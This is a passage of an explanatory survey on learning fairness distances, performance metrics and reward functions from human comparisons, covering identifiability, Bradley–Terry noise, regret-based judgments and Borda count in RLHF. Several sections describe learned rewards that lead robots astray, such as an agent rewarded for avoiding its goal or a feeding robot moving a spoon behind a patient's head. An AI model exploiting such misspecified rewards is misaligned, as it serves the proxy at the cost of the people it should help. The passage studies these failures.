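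With $n$ people and $T$ steps of gradient descent, Olson and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated matrix is at most a constant times

$$e^{-T} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The first term shrinks quickly, so the number of people soon limits accuracy. Doubling that number halves the bound. But the proof assumes that raters answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, and the number of triplets grows as the cube of $n$, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many answers.

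The researchers simulated every answer in the experiments, using the Bradley–Terry model with a random rank-3 matrix as the truth. The experiments used 120 people, 20 features and half of all possible triplets, which required more than 400,000 answers. An expert taking ten seconds per answer would need over 1,100 hours to supply that many. Some of the features came from real data, such as an American census survey and Taiwanese credit card records. Gradient descent converged quickly to the true matrix in every setting of the main comparison.

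Olson and colleagues also trained neural networks to be individually fair under the estimated matrix and checked them against the true one. Their main measure compares a network's error on a person with its error on a similar case chosen because the network does badly on it. A value near 1 indicates fairness. The estimated and true matrices gave values that differed by less than 1% in the five main settings, and by 6% on another dataset about crime in American communities.

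That measure is an average, whereas Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness covers every pair of people and so limits the largest ratio of unequal treatment to distance. Results for this maximum were much less steady. In one synthetic setting, it was 13.6 under the estimated matrix and 26.1 under the true one, so a check using the estimate would have understated it by about half. Olson and colleagues explain that the maximum is volatile, partly because it divides by distances that can be tiny.

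### A method for raters who never err

The earlier *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) does not require the distance to follow any particular formula, but it assumes much more about the rater, a fair-minded expert called the "fairness arbiter". The arbiter answers triplet questions, which are fairly easy, but must sometimes also state the distance between two people as a number. Ilvento considers this very difficult to do consistently, so the method tries to ask for as few numbers as possible.

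Ilvento's method uses an asymmetry in the definition of individual fairness. If a distance is too small, the system has to treat two people more alike than necessary, but it still satisfies the definition. Only a distance that is too large permits unfair treatment, so underestimates are good enough. Ilvento gets them from people's distances to one representative. Suppose Ana is the representative, Ben is 1.41 from her, and Cal is 0.2 from her. Ben and Cal must then be at least 1.21 apart, because otherwise the route from Ana to Ben through Cal would be shorter than the direct one. Their true distance in the kidney example is 1.28.

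The analyst can use triplets alone to put everyone in order of distance from the representative. Each new person joins the list by binary search: the arbiter compares them with the person in the middle, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For 1,000 people, this takes at most ten triplets per person, or fewer than 10,000 in total. Ilvento's distances run from 0 to 1. To find where on the list they pass 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the analyst could run a binary search for each mark, which would take at most 90 numerical answers in total.

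A single representative can produce estimates that are too low to be useful. Two people at equal distances from the representative but in opposite directions get an estimated distance of zero, so the system would have to treat them identically. Adding representatives helps because the system can use the largest of their estimates, which is the closest to the true distance and still doesn't exceed it. To cover people outside the sample, Ilvento proposes training classifiers to predict whether someone lies within a given distance of a representative.

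In the main version, every answer must be exact, and multiple arbiters must agree on everything. A relaxed version lets the arbiter call two distances too close to compare and tolerates limited errors in the numbers. Neither version allows for occasional careless mistakes. A wrong answer early in a binary search puts a person in the wrong half of the list, and no later question in that search corrects it.

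Olson and colleagues' method allows for mistakes and averages over them. It also needs no numerical distances, because it infers the scale from how often mistakes occur. But it assumes a Mahalanobis distance and the Bradley–Terry formula for errors, and it uses far more triplets. Which method suits a real panel of experts depends on how often they contradict themselves, which neither paper measures.

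### Distances that are not linear in the features

A Mahalanobis distance counts a difference of one dependent the same whether it is between none and one or between four and five, but people may feel that the first step matters more. Kernel methods allow for this by replacing the original features with a much larger set of derived ones, such as squares and products, and learning a Mahalanobis distance among those. The analyst doesn't have to list the derived features and needs only a formula, the kernel, for the inner product of any two items' derived features.

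Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, give what they describe as the first guarantee of how many triplets this takes. (An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the space of derived features.) If the analyst learns from $m$ random triplets, the resulting distance predicts new answers almost as well as the best distance of its kind, with a shortfall of at most a constant times

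$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\lambda$ caps the overall size of the matrix. The number of derived features does not appear in the bound and may even be infinite. For an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on $d$ features, the result implies that a number of triplets proportional to $d^2$ is enough.

The guarantee covers only predictions, so the learned distance may not be the true one. A kernel also makes the result harder to inspect, because no single entry in the matrix shows how much a dependent counts.

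### Preferences as triplets with a hidden reference

In Coombs's ideal-point model, a person prefers whichever of two items is nearer to their ideal. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, describe such a preference as a triplet whose reference item is unknown. Preferences are weaker evidence than triplets but far more plentiful, since analysts can often infer them from what people click on or buy.

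Most earlier work on ideal points assumed plain straight-line distance. This cannot represent a shopper who likes one material in a $50 pair of shoes and a different one in a $200 pair, an example from Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*. They were the first to estimate a person's distance and ideal point together. The task looks hard because the unknown matrix multiplies the unknown ideal point $u$. But the term $u^\top M u$ appears in both squared distances, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other:

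$$d_M^2(x_i, u) - d_M^2(x_j, u) = x_i^\top M x_i - x_j^\top M x_j + (x_i - x_j)^\top v, \qquad v = -2Mu.$$

Canal and colleagues treat $v$ as the unknown instead of $u$. The right-hand side is then linear in $M$ and $v$, so each preference becomes a linear inequality, as each triplet did. The analyst can work out $u$ afterwards, except for features with no weight, because the person's favourite value of those features doesn't affect their choices.

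Room temperature gives a small example with one feature, so that $M$ is a single weight $m$. Suppose the analyst could measure exactly how much nearer one temperature is to a person's ideal than another, in squared distance. Comparing 18°C with 25°C gives $-7$, and comparing 20°C with 25°C gives $-15$. The two equations are

$$-301m - 7v = -7, \qquad -225m - 5v = -15,$$

and their only solution is $m = 1$ and $v = -42$. The person's ideal is therefore 21°C.

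### How many people, and how many answers each

Nobody can report such exact measurements, but counting them gives the minimum any method would need. A distance on $d$ features has $D = d(d+1)/2$ unknowns (55 for 10 features), and each person's ideal point adds another $d$. Canal and colleagues show that $K$ people must supply at least $D + dK$ measurements between them, or an average of $d + D/K$ each.

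| People sharing the distance | Measurements each | Measurements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 21 | 105 |
| 11 | 15 | 165 |
| 55 | 11 | 605 |

With more people, each person needs to supply fewer of the measurements that determine the 55 unknowns of the distance, but must still supply the 10 that their own ideal point requires. Canal and colleagues construct sets of questions that reach these minimums, which also require at least 66 different items. A careless choice of questions can fail even with enough measurements, for instance if the answers to too many of them already follow from the others.

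Yes-or-no answers cost more because they reveal only the sign of each measurement. An exact measurement is an equation, and each new independent one reduces the number of unknowns by one. A sign is an inequality, and a finite number of inequalities usually leaves a range of possible values, like the range from 1 to 4 in the example with four items. People also sometimes give the wrong answer. For $m$ yes-or-no answers, Canal and colleagues prove that predictions fall short of the best possible by at most roughly a constant times

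$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + Kd}{m}},$$

leaving out logarithms. For 10 features and 55 people, $d^2 + Kd$ is 650, which is close to the 605 exact measurements in the table. With 650 yes-or-no answers, however, the bound is as large as the constant itself. Reducing it to a tenth of the constant takes 65,000 answers, or about 1,180 per person. Halving it again would take four times as many. These figures say what is certain to be enough, and real data may need less.

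Canal and colleagues also studied real preferences from 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. The features were lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. When the researchers used fewer than 20 pairs per person, one shared distance predicted the remaining preferences slightly better than 48 separate distances did. With more pairs, the separate distances did better. This suggests the shared distance was only an approximation, because pooling should not have hurt if everyone had the same distance.

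The designers of this colour space intended equal distances in it to look equally different. Learning the weights still improved predictions of preferences markedly, and the learned distance depended mostly on lightness. A distance inferred from what people like may therefore differ from one inferred from what looks alike to them. A fairness rule depends on which cases people regard as alike, so triplets are more direct evidence for it than preferences are.

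Low rank would also reduce the number of answers needed here. Canal and colleagues show that if only $r$ combinations of features matter and there are many people, about $r$ answers per person can be enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

### When more people do not help

With 10 features, 11 exact measurements from each of 55 people can be enough to learn the distance, but 10 each are generally not enough, however many people take part. Wang and colleagues prove that with $d$ features and at most $d$ measurements per person, even infinitely many people reveal nothing about the distance for almost any set of items, because every possible matrix fits all the data.

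The room temperature example shows why. There is one feature, so one measurement per person is too few. The person whose comparison of 18°C with 25°C gave $-7$ could have a weight of 1 and an ideal of 21°C, a weight of 2 and an ideal of 21.25°C, or a weight of 0.5 and an ideal of 20.5°C. Each new person adds one equation and one unknown ideal, so the analyst can choose any weight and adjust everyone's ideal to match. Yes-or-no answers carry less information than exact measurements, so they can't determine the weight either.

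This is a serious obstacle when the features come from a neural network. LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features, so each person would have to make more than 4,096 comparisons before anyone could learn anything about a shared distance from the crowd's answers.

The theorem does not apply if many items lie on a few lines or planes. Along a line, the problem is one-dimensional again, and two exact measurements from one person give the squared length of a step in that direction. In the earlier example with entries $a$, $b$ and $c$, a step along the first feature has squared length $a$, a step along the second has squared length $b$, and a step of one unit in both has squared length $a + b + 2c$. Items on three such lines are therefore enough to determine the whole matrix. With 10 features, 55 lines are enough if their directions are varied.

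Wang and colleagues' algorithm learns the distance within each line or plane separately, then looks for the matrix that agrees best with all of these distances. The researchers prove that a person whose ideal point is off a line chooses among the items on that line exactly as someone with an ideal point on it would, so people's ideal points need not lie on the line.

The algorithm was tested on synthetic data with 10 features and noisy yes-or-no answers. With items on 80 lines and enough people for each line, two answers per person were enough to recover the matrix well. Each person answers few questions, but the total number of answers is still large. One set of runs used 60 people per line and four answers from each, or 19,200 answers for 80 lines, to estimate only 55 unknowns. Recovery can also fail when items lie only roughly along the lines.

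Existing items, such as films or chatbot replies, may not be arranged so conveniently, but researchers who write their own cases have more control. For example, patients who differ only in how many years they would gain all lie on one line, and a study could include many such groups.

### Asking a doctor to compare classifiers

Weights can also describe how much each kind of error an AI system makes matters. A classifier that screens for cancer can miss a case or wrongly flag a healthy person, and its developers need to know how to weigh one error against the other. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) propose showing a doctor two classifiers at a time and asking which is better. They call this metric elicitation, where "metric" means a performance score, not a distance.

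In the simplest version, the doctor's score for a classifier is

$$w_1\,\mathrm{TP} + w_2\,\mathrm{TN},$$

where TP is the share of all patients whom the classifier correctly flags as ill, and TN is the share whom it correctly clears. Missed cases and false alarms need no separate weights. The share of patients who are ill is fixed, so every extra case the classifier detects is one fewer that it misses, and the same goes for healthy patients. Doubling both weights changes none of the doctor's answers. The only unknown is their ratio, which the researchers express as an angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, with $w_1 = \cos\theta$ and $w_2 = \sin\theta$.

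Each angle has one best classifier, which flags every patient whose probability of illness is at least $w_2/(w_1 + w_2)$. As the angle rises, this threshold moves from 0%, where the classifier flags everybody, to 100%, where it flags nobody. The doctor's score rises to a single peak and then falls, so a binary search can find the peak.

In each round, the algorithm divides the current range of angles into four equal parts and takes the best classifier at each of the five angles that bound these parts. The doctor makes four comparisons, each between one classifier and the next. The algorithm then keeps the half of the range around the doctor's favourite.

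Suppose a doctor considers one detected cancer worth three correctly cleared patients. The best threshold is then $1/(3+1)$, or 25%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume patients' risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The doctor then prefers whichever classifier has a threshold closer to 25%. The algorithm is given only the doctor's answers, not this threshold or the value the doctor places on each outcome.

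| Round | Thresholds of the five classifiers | Favourite | Range left for $w_1/w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 29%, 50%, 71%, 100% | 29% | above 1 |
| 2 | 0%, 17%, 29%, 40%, 50% | 29% | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| 3 | 17%, 23%, 29%, 35%, 40% | 23% | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| 4 | 17%, 20%, 23%, 26%, 29% | 26% | 2.4 to 3.3 |

Sixteen comparisons have narrowed the ratio to between 2.4 and 3.3. Seven rounds, or 28 comparisons, would narrow the angle to within 0.02 radians, about 1.1°. With that tolerance and a simulated doctor, Hiranandani and colleagues recovered all eight pairs of weights they tested, to within about 0.01. They also prove that no method can make the required number of comparisons grow more slowly as the tolerance shrinks. Choosing the questions matters much more here than it did for maps of items, because there is only one unknown and every round halves its range.

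The last rounds are the hardest for a person to answer. In round 4, the doctor has to choose between thresholds of 23% and 26%. Among 100,000 patients, the higher threshold would miss 764 more cancers and correctly clear 2,314 more healthy people. If one missed cancer counts as much as three correct clearances, the loss is 2,292 and the gain is 2,314, which is almost a tie. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by letting the doctor answer wrongly whenever two scores differ by less than some margin. Their bound on the error in the weights then includes a term that grows with the square root of the margin, so the doctor would have to detect differences a hundred times smaller to make that term ten times smaller.

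The method also works for scores that are ratios, such as the F1 measure, but less precisely. In a simulation, the true coefficients in the denominator of F1 were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, but the algorithm returned 0.25, −0.75 and 0.75. The resulting scores were still nearly proportional to the true ones, so they ranked classifiers in much the same way.

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, extends the approach to classifiers with more than two categories and to scores that penalise unequal performance across groups. Hiranandani suggests that ethicists could make the comparisons for those scores. The thesis also includes a preliminary study in which real users compared classifiers for cancer diagnosis through a web page. Hiranandani reports that the method recovered the users' preferred scores. The study was also meant to guide how to display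 a classifier's errors, since people can only weigh errors if they understand them.

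## What one person's answers leave undetermined

Suppose one person, whose values never change, answers every question an analyst can think of, as many times as the analyst likes. Occasional mistakes average out, and nobody else's opinions get mixed in. Part of what the person values can still be unknown, because different values would have led to exactly the same answers.

### Strong values or careful answers

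In the kidney example, weights of 0.1 per year and 0.5 per dependent gave Ana a lead of 0.5 over a Ben with one dependent, so people chose her 62% of the time. That calculation assumed a fixed amount of noise. A more general version of the Bradley–Terry model divides the lead by a temperature $\tau$, which is higher for people who answer less carefully:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\tau}\right).$$

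*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the temperature reduces how often a person picks the better option from 90% to 75%.

If the temperature and both weights double, Ana leads by 1.0, but dividing by the new temperature of 2 brings this back to 0.5, and she again gets 62% of the choices. The same cancellation happens for every pair of patients, so the answers determine only the ratio $w/\tau$. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which here gives weights of 1/6 and 5/6 and a temperature of about 1.67. This convention adds no evidence about how strongly the person cares. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves just like a very irrational one with a lot at stake.

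This ambiguity doesn't affect who should get the kidney, because one dependent still counts for as much as five years. It does matter if someone wants to compare the person's weights with another person's, or with something measured in other units, such as the cost of an operation.

The problem is worse if the noise varies from item to item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each chatbot reply its own average score and spread, and proves that pairwise preferences cannot determine both. It therefore adds two judgments of each reply by itself, about whether the reply clears a lower and a higher bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a reply clears them 84% and 50% of the time. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their average and standard deviation must both be 1. But this method requires absolute judgments, which comparisons were supposed to make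 unnecessary.

### Ideal points that fit equally well

Even when every feature matters, choices can't fully determine a person's favourite values if some combination of changes cancels out, just as they can't reveal the favourite value of a feature with no weight. Under the claims-only matrix, losing five years and gaining one dependent leaves a patient's claim unchanged, so an ideal recipient with twenty years and two dependents fits the same answers as one with twenty-five years and one dependent.

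Xu and Davenport prove that, when the distance is known, an ideal point is identifiable only if the distance gives some weight to every direction in the space of features. If a direction has a tiny weight, the ideal point's position along it is very hard to estimate but matters very little. They therefore measure the error in an estimated ideal point with the person's own distance, which leaves out differences the person doesn't care about.

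Treating the estimated point as a description of what the person wants is dangerous. If a hospital later gave dependents more weight, the two ideal recipients above would lead it to choose different patients.

### When a wrong reward does no harm

Many AI systems act over a series of steps. A reward function then scores each step, and the total is called the return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged, even with unlimited data, and which would leave the intended result unchanged. Let $f(R)$ be the answers that a reward function $R$ produces, and $g(R)$ the behaviour that is best under it. The ambiguity in the answers is harmless if

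$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In words, any two reward functions that produce the same answers must also recommend the same behaviour.

Imagine a robot that takes parcels from a depot to a house, either past a shop or through a park. It earns 10 points on arrival. The table shows five ways of changing a reward function like this one. (The last two rows use separate examples, explained below.)

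| Change to the reward | Example | Comparisons that cannot detect it | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Every reward doubles | All, if the person never errs | Same |
| Potential shaping | Reaching the shop earns 4 and leaving it costs 4 | Comparisons of whole journeys | Same |
| Masking | Driving through a solid wall earns 1,000 | All comparisons of possible behaviour | Same while the wall stands |
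| Stretching | A prize of 11 becomes 9 | Comparisons of outcomes, if the person never errs | Can change |
| Constant shift | Each step earns 1 instead of costing 1 | Comparisons of clips of equal length | Can change |

With potential shaping, the shop route earns 4 and then 6, while the park route earns 0 and then 10, so both still total 10. The robot can't collect points by visiting the shop repeatedly, because it loses 4 each time it leaves. Comparing only whole journeys will never reveal which version is right, and the robot doesn't need that information. Comparing a clip that ends at the shop with one that ends in the park would reveal it.

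Masking is harmless only while the surroundings stay the same. If builders put a door in the wall, the robot will head straight for it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the stretching example. A safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. The risky action earns 0.5 points on average if the prize is 11 but loses 0.5 if the prize is 9, so it is the better choice only with the larger prize. With either prize, a person who never errs will always prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. The ambiguity does harm here because the best action depends on the size of the prize, which can't be inferred from these answers.

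The analyst can solve this problem by asking the person to choose between the safe outcome and the gamble itself, before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between such lotteries determine the reward function up to scaling, potential shaping and masking, none of which affects the best behaviour as long as the environment stays the same.

### Judging results or judging decisions

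What an analyst infers also depends on how the person is assumed to judge. Most methods that learn rewards from clips, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues call this total the partial return. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best available behaviour. When chance plays no part,

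$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward collected} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step, so $V^*$ at the start is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. It has lost 2 points and has three steps left, so the clip's regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. In the other clip, it takes two steps away, which leaves seven to go, so the regret is 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a person who judges by partial return has no preference. A person who judges by regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

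If the person judges by regret and the analyst assumes partial return, the analyst will conclude that the first clip earned 4 points more than the second. A step towards the goal will then seem worth 2 points more than a step away, although every step actually loses 1 point.

Even when a person does judge clips by partial return, their answers can also fit a reward that leads the robot to behave wrongly. If each step earned 1 point instead of costing 1, both clips would gain 4 points, so the person's answers would stay the same. But a robot that earns points for every step does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments.

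Given unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, a person who judges by regret provably reveals which behaviour is best, even if they never make a mistake. The person ranks the clips with zero regret highest, and those are exactly the clips in which every action is optimal. The proof assumes that the person can recognise optimal behaviour and that they value good decisions over good luck. Such a person would not favour someone for buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

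To see how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues taught participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which rewards appeared as dollars. Fifty people then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model did, but neither predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave.

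With about 180 or more preferences, both models led to near-optimal behaviour in the game. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, it did worse than acting at random.

An experimenter can also change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed participants each clip's regret or partial return, trained them to judge by one or the other, or reworded the question. All three methods moved people's answers towards at least one of the intended preference models. Rewording had significant effects only for some models in some settings, and people who had learned a rule in one game did not carry it over to another. An analyst who leaves the question vague therefore can't be sure what the answers measure.

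*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires people to understand only how the behaviour they are watching would continue, not what the best behaviour would be. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that any model of how people act on their preferences will ever be completely right, so they work out how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. The choice between regret and partial return makes little difference when people judge single chatbot replies, which count as one step, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter when language models carry out longer tasks.

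### Small gains against large ones

Chatbot developers face a version of the problem with the prize of 9 or 11. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two language models. One corrects a dangerous medical error, while the other improves the spelling and style of two other answers. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the developer would much rather have the first.

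The proof needs only two prompts and two models, each better on one of the prompts. Suppose two developers agree about which reply to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They give identical answers to every comparison of replies, yet want different models. An algorithm that receives only those answers must choose the same model for both developers, so it will fail one of them.

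Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask for cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one option is, instead of ordinal feedback, which records only the order. They asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better reply.

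In their most direct test, labellers compared and priced the replies of two models that differed on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of training language models on comparisons, favoured the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 trials. A version that used the prices did so in 90.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where the version with prices was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller had no preference.)

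The comparisons alone were enough in most trials, but did badly when the methods gave different answers. However, labellers had already priced the replies when they chose a model, and some may have picked the model whose replies they had given the higher total price. That would favour the method that used prices. The prices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay.

In a more realistic test, Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on their data. It favoured the better reply about equally often whether trained with prices (51.6%) or with DPO, which doesn't use them (51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to replies with higher prices, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On style, DPO did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%. The prices seem to have shifted the chatbot's successes towards the cases labellers cared about more, as intended.

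### Do choice frequencies measure strength?

Defenders of comparisons can reply that how often a person chooses one option over another shows how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum's proof covers data that record only which option is better, but under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies also depend on how much better it is.

This works for the gamble. Suppose the person's temperature is 10. They choose playing safe over losing in 73% of comparisons. They choose winning over playing safe in 75% of comparisons if the prize is 11, and in 71% if it is 9. Without knowing the temperature, the analyst can tell whether the gamble is worth taking by checking which of the two choices the person makes more reliably. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with Bradley–Terry noise at a known temperature, comparisons of all possible clips, including clips of different lengths,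 determine the reward for every possible step. Noisy answers are therefore more informative than perfect ones, as they were for maps built from triplets.

In practice, the method works only if people make enough mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the person would fail to choose winning about once in 60,000 answers if the prize were 11, and once in 8,000 if it were 9. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) suggests using response times when mistakes are this rare, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) models the strength of the preference and the person's caution as separate quantities. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), how much response times reveal also depends on assumptions about the noise.

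More basically, how often people choose one reply over another may not measure how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would almost always choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large. Response times may not help either, since a spelling mistake can be quicker to spot than a dangerous dose.

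Whitfill and Slocum also found that a model trained on prices predicted new prices with a mean squared error 56% smaller than a model trained on comparisons. This shows that the prices contain consistent information. But training on prices gives a model an advantage in predicting prices, so the result is weaker evidence that prices measure what people value.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) raises the opposite problem, that a preference can look weak because the difference is hard to see. People may choose each of two replies half the time because the replies are equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that few readers notice. Limited attention only rescales the reward if every comparison gets the same amount, but it can reverse the ranking if the amount varies.

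In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. The person chooses A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, but notices the difference between B and C more easily and chooses B over C 88% of the time. Most answers are therefore correct for every pair. However, when each pair comes up equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks items by their total wins. With 100 comparisons for each pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128, so the model ranks B first, and more answers of the same kind would not correct this.

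Xing also proves that an analyst cannot use choice frequencies alone to separate reward, attention and a person's default habits (such as favouring longer replies). Any reward function fits the data if the analyst can assume any habits.

An even split in a person's answers can also come from conflicting priorities rather than indifference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich with one that will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. Someone might answer both questions at random, the first because nothing important is at stake and the second because two strong priorities conflict. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision often made learning considerably faster.

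So choice frequencies measure strength only if the chance of error depends on how much is at stake and on nothing else. The frequencies can sometimes show that this assumption is false, as in Xing's example, where no set of scores fits all three. But if the person always overlooks the same kind of flaw, the answers may fit the model perfectly.

### Features nobody recorded

Suppose the analyst records how many years each patient would gain but not how many dependents they have. In the cases the person sees, every ten extra years come with one fewer dependent. The person values ten years at 1.0 point, but having one fewer dependent subtracts 0.5, so the person chooses as if ten years were worth 0.5. The fitted weight for a year is 0.05 instead of 0.1, however many answers the person gives. This weight predicts choices well for patients who follow the pattern, but undervalues years for other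 patients.

Economists have found the same effect in real choices. *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* examines how customers chose between cable, satellite and antenna television. Correcting for unrecorded attributes made customers appear substantially more sensitive to price. Better services tend to cost more, so when a model leaves out quality, customers who are willing to pay for it can appear indifferent to price.

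Leaving out a feature distorts the other features' weights even when it is unrelated to them. The person's choices then look noisier, and since the analyst can't separate noise from the scale of the weights, the remaining weights shrink towards zero. *Omitted variables and misspecified disturbances in the logit model* (2005) reports simulations in which this shrinkage did not carry over to the features' estimated effects on the outcome. But Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, warns against comparing such weights between groups, or between models with different features, since a smaller weight may only mean that the model left out more of what influenced the choices.

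Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how omitting a feature from a reward model affects a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated the preferences from a known reward function. The trained robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had information about the food, and 4% of the time when it didn't. Without that information, the reward model gave too much weight to bringing the spoon near the mouth, so the robot did that and spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so that information was essential for learning the reward from preferences but not for doing the task.

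A reward model can learn the wrong feature, even when the right one is recorded, if the two always vary together. In most of Tien and colleagues' training examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth, so it rewarded moving the spoon behind the patient's head. It still predicted 97.6% of new preferences correctly, because the test examples followed the same pattern. Comparisons in which the spoon had already moved too far would have exposed the mistake.

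Some considerations depend on a whole set of decisions rather than on any single case. Suppose a person wants men and women to receive equal shares of the available kidneys. Asked to choose between one man and one woman, they would favour whichever sex had received fewer so far. The question doesn't include that information, so the reasons for favouring each can cancel out, and the answer then doesn't reflect the person's priority. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases cannot reveal the most extreme priorities of this kind, even to an analyst who suspects they exist. They suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those statements to interpret the comparisons.

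## What a crowd's answers leave undetermined

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, often without recording who gave which answer, and fit a single set of scores to the pool. The ambiguities in each person's answers remain, and disagreement between people adds new ones.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Reply A leaves out the grant, and reply B explains it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of students gain 1 point from A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 points from B and nothing from A. If students always choose the reply that helps them more, A wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry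 model gives it the higher score. But A's average benefit is 0.6 points, while B's is 4.

### What a single set of scores recovers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such a pool ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. For $n$ options,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

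The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair is compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. It holds because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number of wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO, which trains a language model without a separate reward model, also follows Borda count.

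Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are two options, but with three it can pick a different one. Suppose the chatbot has a third reply, C, and the students' gains are as follows.

| Students | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A has the highest average benefit, and 60% of students prefer it to either alternative. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The model therefore ranks B first, although it would rank A first if nobody had been asked about C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model can depart from the order of average benefit even when the majority favours the option with the higher average benefit in every pair.

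The 60% could make their preferred option, A, win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who train a reward model have the same incentive.

Borda count depends only on how each person orders the options, so a life-changing benefit can count for no more than a trivial one. It still gives the same ranking as average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example does not meet that condition, because B's benefit to students varies from 0 to 10 and A's only from 0 to 1.

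Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons like these, however many it receives. For example, if the 40% gained 1 point from B instead of 10, they would give the same answers, but A would have the higher average.

Mistakes can help, as they did with one person's answers. If students choose with Bradley–Terry noise at a temperature of 1, the 60% who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40% almost never do. A's overall share falls to 44%, and B ranks first. But this happens only if the majority's preference is weak enough to cause frequent mistakes. If every gain were three times as large, A would win 57% of comparisons and rank first again.

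### When no set of scores fits

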